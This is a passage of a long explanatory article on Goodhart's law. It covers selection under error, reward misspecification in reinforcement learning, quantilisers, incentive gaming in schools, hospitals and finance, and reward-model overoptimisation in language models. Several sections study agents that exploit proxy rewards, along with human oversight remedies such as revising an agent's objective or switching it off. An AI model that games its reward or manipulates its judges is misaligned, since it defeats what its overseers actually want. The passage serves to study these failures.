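The theorems describe the limit, so Kwa and colleagues also ran simulations, taking the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 options. They set the standard deviation of quality to twice that of the error, except for one error distribution with infinite variance. With normal errors, the winner's quality kept rising as the number of options grew. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it rose and then fell in all six combinations they tried, and in five of them the decline began after only about 100 to 1,000 options. With the infinite-variance error,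 the winner was never much better than a random option.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a puzzling exception in numerical work on log-normal errors, where average quality rose, fell, and then rose to a new high. They warn that the computation may be unreliable. Even if it is correct, the recovery can only be temporary, because the first threshold theorem implies that average quality must eventually return to its starting point when quality is bounded and errors are subexponential, as they are in this example.

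### When error depends on quality

When errors are independent of quality, the weight $w_t(v)$ never falls as quality rises, so selecting on the score cannot make average quality worse than choosing at random would. If harder selection lowers average quality, it only undoes gains from milder selection.

That protection disappears when errors depend on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but their tail grows heavier as quality gets worse. As selection becomes more extreme, it favours worse and worse options, and the average quality of those selected falls without limit.

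Light tails don't guarantee success either. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality is standard normal. Options with a quality between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, so every condition that seemed to make selection safe still holds except independence. But an option without an error must be 10 standard deviations better than average to score 10, while an option of quality 1 needs an error of only 4.5 standard deviations. Nearly all the highest scores therefore belong to options with a quality between −1 and 1, and the average quality of the selected options stays bounded however high the threshold.

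*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a blog post that presents the threshold argument informally, acknowledges that quality and error are not independent in practice. Its example is a person who rates plans for making AI safe. Elaborate plans probably have larger effects, good or bad, and are harder to judge, so quality and error both vary more among them. Sometimes the dependence helps, since a plan with a formal proof may be both better and easier to check.

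A reviewer of the post objects more fundamentally that error may not behave like random noise. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but they would not in a world filled with artificial faces. Similarly, a human judge may be reliable on ordinary proposals but useless on one written to manipulate her. The theorems can still apply in principle if someone describes how error and quality vary together, but that description is missing when a proxy is used in unfamiliar conditions.

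Even a simple feedback loop can create this kind of dependence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose user has a fixed taste but also comes to want more of what the system has already shown. They scored 100,000 versions of the system on a simulated user whose wants shifted less easily than the real user's. Across all versions, the score had a correlation of 0.8 with the real user's satisfaction. The version with the highest score, 61,099, produced a satisfaction of 986, while the best available version produced 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat this result as suggestive, not as evidence about real recommender systems.

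### How often proxies fail in small decision problems

When an agent learns a policy, each action affects what it can do next, which is not the case when it only picks from a list. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a mistaken reward causes trouble in this setting. They used small artificial worlds, including grids, decision trees and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states. In each world, they drew a true reward at random and made proxies by mixing it with a second random reward in different proportions. They then optimised each proxy increasingly strongly and tracked the true reward.

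The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The drop was less severe for agents that discount future rewards heavily. The percentage depends on how Karwowski and colleagues generated their proxies, so it is not an estimate of how often rewards designed by engineers would fail.

They explain this geometrically, representing each policy as a point whose coordinates show how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. The expected return is the sum of these coordinates weighted by their rewards, so each reward function corresponds to a direction. The possible policies form a shape with flat sides, because an agent cannot take an action more than 100% of the time.

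For example, suppose a warehouse robot packs an amount $x$ and scans an amount $y$, each between 0 and 1. The owner values $x - 0.3y$, because needless scanning causes delays, but the robot's reward is $x + 0.5y$. Starting from $x = y = 0$, the robot raises its reward fastest by increasing scanning half as much as packing. This takes it to $x = 1$, $y = 0.5$, where the true value is 0.85. It can't pack any more, so it can raise its reward only by scanning more. When it reaches $y = 1$, its reward has risen from 1.25 to 1.5, but the true value has fallen to 0.70.

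The two rewards point in directions 43° apart, close enough for both to rise while the robot could move freely. Once it hit a limit, the only direction left raised one reward and lowered the other. Karwowski and colleagues argue that such changes of direction become riskier as optimisation continues, because each new stretch gains less proxy reward for the distance travelled.

This suggests a rule for stopping. If an engineer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$, she should stop as soon as

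$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy return}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert$$

where $\lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert$ is the length of the proxy's direction vector. For the robot, the right-hand side is 0.77. The first stretch gains 1.12 per unit of distance and the second gains 0.5, so she would stop at the corner, before the true value fell. If she wrongly believed that the angle was at most 25°, the limit would be 0.47 and she would let the robot carry on.

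In the experiments, where the researchers knew the angle, the rule prevented every drop. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops optimisation when continuing could lower the true reward for any direction within the angle, even if it would raise the reward for most of them. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a drop is essential. An engineer could estimate the angle from a sample of expert judgements, but the guarantee fails if the estimate is too small.

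### Very capable agents and fixed objectives

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell an extremely capable agent to make its objective safe. They call an objective consequentialist if it rewards outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. The designer fixes the proxy in advance, and the agent then learns exactly how its environment works and finds the policy that maximises the proxy.

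Marklund and colleagues call an agent's performance catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold set somewhere between the performance of two ignorant agents. The first knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes, and is useless but mostly harmless. For instance, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably just fall over. The second understands its environment perfectly but maximises an arbitrary reward, and its competence makes it dangerous because it could rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

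Their main theorem gives the minimum information, in bits, that the proxy must carry about the true reward if maximising it is to reach the safety threshold $s$:

$$\text{bits} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{a}\left[s\log_2\frac{s}{b} + (1-s)\log_2\frac{1-s}{1-b}\right]$$

Here $b$ is the mean true reward from maximising an arbitrary objective, plus half its standard deviation, and $a$ is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so she has to identify roughly $1/a$ acceptable ones before she can expect one of them to be available.

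Suppose $s$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.01, so the bracket is about 2.3 bits. If $a$ is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is easy to supply. If $a$ is one in $10^{15}$, it needs at least about 290 terabytes. The conclusion that safe objectives are out of reach therefore depends on individual outcomes being extremely hard to attain, or on acceptable ones being extremely rare. Marklund and colleagues think both are true when an outcome is a record of everything an agent will observe.

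The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one reveals nothing about the others. But someone who dislikes a blackout in one town will almost certainly dislike one in the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with identical rewards, where $a$ becomes the chance of reaching a whole group. They argue that the bound would stay large if similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But if the agent could reach some broad group half the time, the bound in the example would fall below five bits. The theorem would then no longer give a reason to expect catastrophe, though the objective could still be unsafe because the bound is only a minimum.

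Their other main result is that limiting an agent's capability can beat both extremes. The limited agent starts with the policies that look best to somebody who knows nothing about the environment, then shifts probability towards those with a higher proxy return, weighting each by $e^{\lambda \times \text{proxy return}}$, where $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure. When $\lambda$ is zero, the agent chooses among the starting policies at random, and as $\lambda$ grows, it gets closer to always choosing the one with the highest proxy return.

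Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive $\lambda$ do better than the uninformed starting point, provided that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. They call this Goldilocks' law. Their proof uses a proxy made of a small multiple of the true reward plus independent noise. Increasing $\lambda$ slightly from zero then raises the true value on average, because better policies tend to have higher proxy returns. The result does not help a designer find a good level of pressure, and the improvement could be tiny.

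The results apply less directly to systems whose training ends early and whose parameters then stay fixed. Marklund and colleagues note that such systems do not explicitly maximise an objective once in use, although they might behave as if they did. The results also assume a fixed proxy, which does not hold if the designer can revise the objective as the agent acts. Marklund and colleagues suggest such revision as a way to reduce risk without limiting capability as much.

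Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation because they cannot know in advance where a proxy will break down. The tail of the error depends on the true goal, which nobody can write down exactly. Maier and colleagues consider strong Goodhart failure a plausible default, since complex human preferences leave many ways for a proxy to go wrong. They argue for this but do not measure it, and Kwa and colleagues found mostly light-tailed scores in the two reward models they tested. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, but a developer who cannot estimate the breaking point cannot tell how large the margin should be.

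### Sampling from the top instead of taking the maximum

A quantiliser limits optimisation without an estimate of the error. Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed the idea in 2016. The agent starts with a base distribution over its options, such as the actions a person might ordinarily take. It ranks the options by score and draws at random from the top fraction $q$ of that distribution, keeping their relative probabilities. With $q = 1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

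No option can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. For any cost $c$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$E_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,E_{\text{base}}[c]$$

If the base actions cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantiliser with $q = 1\%$ causes one at most once in 10,000 choices. This bound holds however heavy the tail of the error is and however error depends on quality, so it covers cases where the threshold theorems fail.

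The publisher with the careless clerk could use the same method. If she draws from the top 10% of manuscripts, the average quality is 1.7 and only 1% of her choices are mistyped. With the top 1%, the average rises to 2.4, but one choice in ten is mistyped, the most the bound allows. With the top 0.2%, half her choices are mistyped and the average falls back to 1.7. With the top 0.1%, nearly all are mistyped and the average is close to zero. The guarantee limits the harm at each value of $q$, but the best value depends on an error rate she may not know.

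The exponential weights in Marklund and colleagues' theorem have no such cap. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an extra 100 points makes a manuscript $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely to be chosen. The publisher would choose a manuscript with a mistyped score 96% of the time, and the average quality of the chosen manuscripts would be only 0.1.

A quantiliser's safety depends on its base distribution. If actions drawn from it have a 2% chance of disaster, the upper bound on that chance for a quantiliser with $q = 1\%$ is above one, so it guarantees nothing. The method also gives up the very best options, so it suits tasks where something in the top few per cent is good enough.

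Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. If an agent draws from the top 10% at each of ten decisions, a particular sequence of actions can become up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the base distribution. Ranking whole plans and drawing once from the top 10% limits the factor to ten, but the agent then needs a base distribution over complete plans and a way to score them before it acts.

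## Measured performance in economics and finance

People whose pay or reputation depends on a score have a reason to distort it deliberately, which nobody did in most of the examples so far. They may also neglect whatever the score leaves out. Economists have studied both problems since the 1970s, when targets for the money supply began to fail.

### Monetary targets and Goodhart's remark

In May 1971 the Bank of England proposed to stop controlling bank lending directly and instead rely on interest rates and trading government debt. *Competition and credit control* (2015) describes this change as a landmark. Goodhart, who was an adviser at the Bank, called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984).

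Other central banks were also looking for ways to control inflation, and many adopted targets for the growth of the money supply. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that each country tended to choose the measure of money that had had the most stable relationship with national income until then. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property crash explained some of this, but he was struck that the relationships for the chosen measures seemed to have deteriorated most.

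The optimiser's curse could have produced some of that pattern without any change in behaviour, since the record of the best-performing measure was probably due in part to luck. But banks and companies did change their behaviour. Goodhart and Crockett, in *The importance of money*, had already pointed out that there is no clear line in practice between money and other assets. Suppose a company borrows £1 million from one bank and deposits it at another that pays a higher rate. The deposit adds £1 million to the money supply, although the company spends nothing. Competition for deposits after 1971 sometimes made this profitable in Britain.

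Goodhart stated his law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. He says he meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited evidence and did not expect anyone to use it seriously. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) joked that the law also worked in reverse: the Chancellor had just set a target for one measure of money, and because nobody would take the target seriously, the measure would become reliable again.

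The American economist Robert Lucas published a more systematic argument in 1976. He warned that a relationship estimated under one policy may depend on what people expect that policy to be. For example, suppose that, in percentages,

$$\text{unemployment} = 5 - 0.5\,(\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

As long as people expect 2% inflation, years with 6% inflation will have 3% unemployment. A government that sees these figures may aim for 6% inflation permanently. Once people expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5%, and the government has gained nothing from the extra inflation. Goodhart regards this as the core of his own law but says his law is more general. Officials who have set a target also want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or tolerate manipulation by others.

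Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Manheim and Garrabrant quote this wording and add that Campbell arguably came before Goodhart. Campbell was concerned with people who deliberately distort an indicator, and with the harm this does to the activity it is supposed to monitor. In Lucas's example, workers revise their expectations, but nobody is trying to mislead the government.

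### A bonus for one of two tasks

A measure can do damage even if everyone is honest and the measure is accurate. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed this with a model of an employee who has several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure.

Take a teacher who spends $e_1$ hours a week preparing pupils for a test and $e_2$ hours on things the test does not cover, such as curiosity and essay writing. The school sees only the test results, which reflect $e_1$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. It pays her a salary plus a bonus of $b$ pounds for each measured hour. Her personal cost of effort, in pounds, is

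$$C(e_1,e_2) = \tfrac12 e_1^2 + \tfrac12 e_2^2 + k\,e_1e_2 - m(e_1+e_2)$$

The last term represents her enjoyment of teaching, which gives her a reason to work without a bonus. The number $k$, between 0 and 1, says how much an hour on one task makes an hour on the other more tiring. She works on each task until another hour costs her as much as it earns, so $e_1 + ke_2 - m = b$ and $e_2 + ke_1 - m = 0$. The solution is

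$$e_1 = \frac{m}{1+k} + \frac{b}{1-k^2}, \qquad e_2 = \frac{m}{1+k} - \frac{k\,b}{1-k^2}$$

A larger bonus therefore raises $e_1$ and lowers $e_2$ whenever $k$ is above zero.

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the value to the school of an hour on each task. The bonus also makes her pay uncertain, which costs her $\tfrac12 r\sigma^2b^2$ if her risk aversion is $r$. The best bonus maximises the combined gain, which is the value of her work minus both of her costs. The salary only moves money from one side to the other, so it drops out, and the answer is

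$$b^* = \frac{p_1 - k\,p_2}{1 + r\sigma^2(1-k^2)}$$

Suppose $k = 0.5$, $m = 15$, $r\sigma^2 = 4/3$ and an hour of test preparation is worth £12.

| Bonus per measured hour (£) | Hours on the test | Hours on other learning | Combined gain if other learning is worth £12 an hour (£) | Combined gain if it is worth £24 an hour (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 390 | **510** |
| 3 | 14 | 8 | **402** | 498 |
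| 6 | 18 | 6 | 390 | 462 |
| 9 | 22 | 4 | 354 | 402 |

When test preparation and other learning are both worth £12 an hour, the best bonus is £3. It would be about £5 if the tasks did not compete for the teacher's energy ($k = 0$). When other learning is worth £24 an hour, each £3 added to the bonus adds four hours of test preparation, worth £48, and removes two hours of other learning, also worth £48. The school gains nothing, while the teacher works longer and bears more risk, so flat pay is best.

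In general, if the school cannot charge the teacher for good test results, flat pay is best when $p_1 \le k\,p_2$. When $p_1 < k\,p_2$, the formula gives a negative bonus, so the school would ideally impose such a charge. The condition does not involve $\sigma^2$, so a more accurate test cannot make a bonus worthwhile.

Holmström and Milgrom also considered an employee who cares how many hours she works but not how she divides them between tasks. Even a tiny bonus for the measured task would lead her to spend all her time on it. If the other task is essential, a flat salary is best, provided she is motivated enough to do some work without a bonus. They suggested that employers could give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, so that a bonus for one would not draw effort from the other.

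### Proxies that omit a goal

Designers of AI systems have a similar problem because they must specify what the system should achieve. Marklund and colleagues note that choosing a reward function is closely related to designing incentives for an employee whose actions are hard to observe. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the proxy.

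Their example is a system that recommends content and affects four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value $V$ is their sum. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

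Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, while diversity and well-being start at 7 each, for a true value of 16. As the system raises the two measured attributes, revenue and engagement, the true value climbs to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. The system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, which lowers the true value to 14.1, less than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

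Their main theorem says when such losses have no limit. Let $s$ be the state of the world, and let $C(s) \le 0$ describe the states that are possible. Both $V$ and $C$ increase with every attribute, so improving one attribute uses up resources and reducing one frees them. The theorem has two conditions:

- for every value $v$, the set of possible states with $V(s) \ge v$ is closed and bounded, which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable;
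- at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, fully optimising any continuous proxy that increases with the attributes it measures eventually pushes the true value below any given level. If the first condition fails, at least one proxy can be optimised in a way that avoids this result. The loss in the content example stopped at zero because negative values, once squared, also use up resources, so the theorem does not cover them.

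With a small change to the example, the true value no longer has a lower bound. Suppose the system divides 100 units of screen space among the four goals, and the true value is the sum of the logarithms of their shares. The system starts with 10 units each for revenue and engagement and 40 for each of the two omitted goals. As it shifts space equally from the omitted goals to revenue and engagement, the true value peaks when each goal has 25 units and returns to its starting level when revenue and engagement have 40 each. It then falls without limit as the shares of the omitted goals approach zero.

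The conditions tend to hold when each further improvement in an attribute adds less value for the resources it uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this ratio the attribute's sensitivity:

$$\text{sensitivity of } i = \frac{\partial V/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

At the start of the first example, the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for diversity, so moving resources to revenue is worthwhile. At the peak, the four sensitivities are equal.

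The teacher's employer can avoid the problem by paying her a flat salary, because she enjoys teaching. A machine whose only goal is its proxy would do nothing useful without it, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies. One is to require the machine to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. But designers would then have to protect many attributes that they may not be able to list.

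In the other, a person watches the machine and regularly changes its proxy or switches it off. This can fail if the machine destroys a lot of something valuable for a tiny gain in its score. In that worst case, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. But if the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly enough, the person can guarantee an improvement by always putting the most sensitive attributes in the proxy. In the content example, she would start with revenue and engagement in the proxy and stop when all four attributes reached 5.

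Combining the remedies works even better. If $V$ and the constraint are suitably curved, the process converges to the best possible state when the proxy always contains the most and least sensitive attributes and everything else stays fixed. But the person has to know the sensitivities of attributes she left out of the proxy because they were hard to specify.

### Evidence from classrooms and hospitals

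In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt used test results from 1993 to 2000 to look for teachers in Chicago's public schools who altered their pupils' answers. They searched for two signs of cheating. The first was a jump in a class's scores that did not last into the next year. The second was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as a run of identical answers from many pupils, or pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. They estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms a year.

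In 1996 the city began putting schools with low reading scores on probation and making low-scoring pupils in some grades repeat a year. Cheating then became more common in low-achieving classrooms, where teachers had the most to fear.

A later experiment tested whether the method identified the right teachers. In 2002 the school system retested about 120 classrooms, with outside staff controlling the answer sheets. Some classrooms were suspected of cheating, some had made large gains without suspicious answers, and others were chosen at random. Scores fell by more than a grade level on average in the suspected classrooms and changed little in the other groups. The method finds only fairly blatant cheating, so the estimate of 4% to 5% is probably too low.

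Cheating is an extreme response to a bonus, and *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) describes a case closer to the model of two tasks. A charity randomly chose 50 of 100 Kenyan primary schools and offered their teachers prizes worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary if pupils did well in district exams. The scheme ran for two years and penalised schools for pupils who missed the exams.

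More pupils took the exams, and by the second year scores in the prize schools were about 0.14 standard deviations higher. On a separate exam that did not affect the prizes, pupils in these schools did no better than the others. Teachers held more exam-preparation sessions, but they were absent as often as before and set no more homework. The prizes therefore mainly improved results on the exams used to award them. Holmström and Milgrom's model also predicts a more damaging effect, that other learning suffers, but the experiment did not find this.

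Some targets produce both gaming and real improvement. England's health service told emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge almost all patients within four hours, and a suspiciously large number of patients left just before the deadline. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye compared actual waiting times with an estimate of waiting times without the target. They found that the target cut affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and their mortality by 14%. Doctors also admitted more patients, which raised costs. These findings depend on the accuracy of the estimated comparison, but they are a good reason not to treat signs of gaming as proof that a target has failed.

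### Losses beyond the cutoff

In finance, an agent can manipulate a summary statistic without falsifying any data if she chooses gambles whose bad outcomes lie in the part of the distribution that the statistic does not measure.

Suppose a trader holds a position that gains £1 with 99% probability and loses £150 otherwise. Its mean is

$$0.99\times 1 - 0.01\times 150 = -0.51$$

so it loses money on average. Value at risk at the 95% level, the loss that she exceeds in at most 5% of cases, is −£1. In other words, it shows a gain. Expected shortfall at the 97.5% level averages the worst 2.5% of cases, which consist of a 1% chance of losing £150 and a 1.5% chance of gaining £1:

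$$\mathrm{ES} = \frac{0.01\times 150 - 0.015\times 1}{0.025} = 59.4$$

Making the position 1,000 times as large raises the usual gain to £1,000 and the possible loss to £150,000, but value at risk still shows no loss. A limit on value at risk would therefore not restrain the trader. If she earns a share of the profits and can leave after a large loss, she has good reason to make the position as large as she can.

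A trader who doesn't mean to deceive anyone may do something similar. In 2001 Suleyman Basak and Alexander Shapiro worked out the best strategy for an investor who must keep her value at risk below a limit. She may exceed the permitted loss in, say, 5% of cases, so she leaves herself unprotected in the cases where protection costs most. Those are the worst markets, when everybody wants protection, and her losses in them can be larger than if she had faced no limit.

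### Inflated Sharpe ratios

Investors often compare funds by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average of a fund's returns in excess of cash, divided by their standard deviation. A manager can raise it by selling insurance against rare disasters. The premiums arrive steadily, so until a disaster happens the average is high and the standard deviation is low.

Suppose there are two funds and cash earns nothing. The ordinary fund gains 4% or loses 2% each month with equal probability. The insurance fund has a 1% chance each month of losing 60%, and otherwise gains 2% or nothing with equal probability. Both average 1% a month when the 60% loss doesn't occur. The insurance fund has a 55% chance of going five years without that loss, and if it does, its annual Sharpe ratio for the period will be about 3.5, against 1.2 for the ordinary fund. Its true ratio, which includes the risk of the 60% loss,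 is 0.22.

A manager can raise her fund's Sharpe ratio by throwing money away. Suppose the fund loses 2% in 30% of months, gains 2% in 60% and gains 30% in the remaining 10%. Its monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.40. If the manager discarded the part of any gain above 10%, the ratio would rise to 0.48, because the standard deviation would fall proportionately more than the mean. In practice, she would sell the right to those excess gains and use the money to improve her returns in ordinary months.

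A fund manager can also adjust how much risk she takes based on her record so far. After a lucky start, she can take less risk so that later months do not dilute a good average, and after a bad start, she can take more. In *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, Goetzmann and colleagues (2007) found that such tactics could substantially raise popular performance measures even when trading costs were high.

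They asked what form a measure must take so that a manager with no special information cannot expect to improve her score by departing from the benchmark. It should increase with every return, so that throwing money away never helps, and it should penalise risk. It should also treat each month separately, so that a manager has no reason to change her risk after a good or bad start. Together with a condition that makes it consistent with market prices, these requirements lead to an average of power utility. For $T$ monthly returns $r_t$ above cash, the measure is

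$$\Theta = \frac{12}{1-\eta}\,\ln\!\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1+r_t)^{1-\eta}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the risk aversion used in earlier examples. The result is the steady annual return above cash that would be as good as the fund's record. The table uses $\eta = 3$.

| Fund and record | Annual Sharpe ratio | Manipulation-proof measure (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fund | 1.2 | **10.4** |
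| Insurance fund, five years without a disaster | **3.5** | **11.8** |
| Insurance fund, five years with one disaster | 0.0 | −39.7 |
| Insurance fund, long run | 0.2 | −19.6 |

In the years without a disaster, the insurance fund still scores slightly higher. The measure removes the extra reward for smooth returns, and a disaster lowers the score severely once it has happened, but a loss that is missing from the record cannot affect the score. "Manipulation-proof" refers to the score a manager can expect across all the records she might end up with, including the ones with disasters.

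Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2010 that no pay scheme based only on a record of returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones who imitate them. Delaying bonuses or taking them back after losses does not remove the problem. Investors also need to see what the manager holds, because her positions can reveal that she has sold insurance, even if no one has made a claim yet.

### The Basel Committee's change of measure

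Bank supervisors can inspect positions, but they need a number to decide how much capital a bank must hold against trading losses. From 1996, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, let banks calculate this requirement from their own estimates of value at risk at the 99% level. In the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, trading losses far exceeded the capital that banks held against them. In 2012 the committee proposed replacing value at risk with expected shortfall, mainly because value at risk does not measure the size of losses beyond the chosen level. It adopted the change in 2016 and revised the rules in 2019.

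The new measure, expected shortfall, averages the losses in the worst 2.5% of cases. For normally distributed returns, it is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as value at risk at 99%, which is 2.33. The two measures differ more for positions with rare, large losses. If the trader in the earlier example reduces her chance of losing £150 from 1% to 0.9%, value at risk at 99% is a gain of £1, while expected shortfall is a loss of about £53.

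Expected shortfall is harder to estimate because it depends on few observations. The worst 2.5% of a year's roughly 250 trading days is only about six days. The rules require banks to calibrate their estimates to a period of severe market stress, which helps only if that period included the kind of loss that matters in the next crisis.

Expected shortfall also doesn't reflect how losses are spread within the tail. A 2.5% chance of losing £60 and a 0.1% chance of losing £1,500 both have an expected shortfall of £60 if the trader otherwise breaks even. Both count equally against a limit based on expected shortfall, although the second could bankrupt the bank.

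The rules still use value at risk, partly because no score can rank estimates of expected shortfall on their own (see the discussion of forecasts). Supervisors check a bank's model by counting the days on which losses exceed its value at risk. A trading desk fails if this happens more than 12 times in a year at the 99% level or more than 30 times at 97.5%. A desk that took the trader's revised position anew each day would expect two or three such losses a year and would usually pass. Each loss above value at risk counts once, whether it is £150 or £150 million.

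In 2002, Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, proposed a corollary to Goodhart's law, that a risk model breaks down when regulators use it. Banks with similar models and limits all try to sell when measured risk rises. Their sales push prices down further, and assets that used to move independently begin to fall together. Replacing one statistic with another does not prevent this, because the model is still estimated on data from a period when fewer banks were acting on it.

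Regulators have been slow to adopt the new market-risk rules. Canada and Japan began applying them to large banks by 2024, and Switzerland followed in January 2025. In 2025 the European Commission postponed its version to January 2027. Britain plans to introduce most of its rules on that date, but has delayed until January 2028 the part that lets banks use their own expected-shortfall models. American regulators proposed a version in 2023 and began rewriting it after strong opposition from banks. In 2026 many of the world's largest banks therefore still calculate their trading capital from value at risk. Even under the new rules, banks may use a standard formula set by regulators instead of their own expected-shortfall model, and many prefer the formula because approval for a model is expensive and hard to keep.

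## Learned rewards in language models

Unlike expected shortfall, the quality of an answer to an open-ended question has no known formula, so developers of language models usually train a second model, the reward model, to score the first one's responses. The reward model outputs the score $U$, and the error $X$ is the difference between $U$ and the response's real quality $V$.

### How developers train and use a reward model

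People, or sometimes another AI system, read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model gives each response a number, and training adjusts these numbers until their differences predict the choices. Under the usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model,

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(y_1)-U(y_2))}}$$

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. The labels show which response is better but not by how much, so a score far above anything in the training data is an extrapolation.

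A developer can use the reward model in two main ways. The first, best-of-$n$, draws $n$ responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged, and no response becomes more than $n$ times as likely as it was under the model alone. A quantiliser with $q = 1/n$ gives the same guarantee.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Let $\pi_0$ be the base policy, the model's distribution over responses before this training, and let $\pi$ be the policy afterwards. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$:

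$$\max_\pi\; E_\pi[U] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = E_\pi\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

If this problem has a solution, it multiplies the base probability of each response by $e^{U(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A smaller $\beta$ therefore means stronger optimisation. The penalty is used in the hope that the reward model will be accurate on responses like those in its training data.

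KL divergence also roughly measures how strongly best-of-$n$ sampling optimises. The divergence of best-of-$n$ from the base policy is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for the best of 1,000 responses and 10 nats for the best of 60,000.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Developers had often seen responses get worse after too much training against a reward model, but measuring the effect required more human judgements than they could afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against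 each proxy.

The gold score rose at first and later fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the base policy, two simple curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ between the two methods. The first curve peaks at $d = a/2b$. If $a$ were 1 and $b$ were 0.2, for example, the peak would be at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. The gain there would be 1.25, compared with 1.16 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then successfully predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

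Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so developers could optimise against them for longer. More training data helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters, started out better than a smaller one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score surprisingly peaked at almost the same distance.

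The gold score at any given distance from the base policy was about the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

They link the two constants to the types of Goodhart's law described earlier. Regressional error reduces $a$, because some of the optimisation goes into selecting noise. They expect $b$ to come mainly from extremal error. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, because that was true of all the answers in its training data, and then keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

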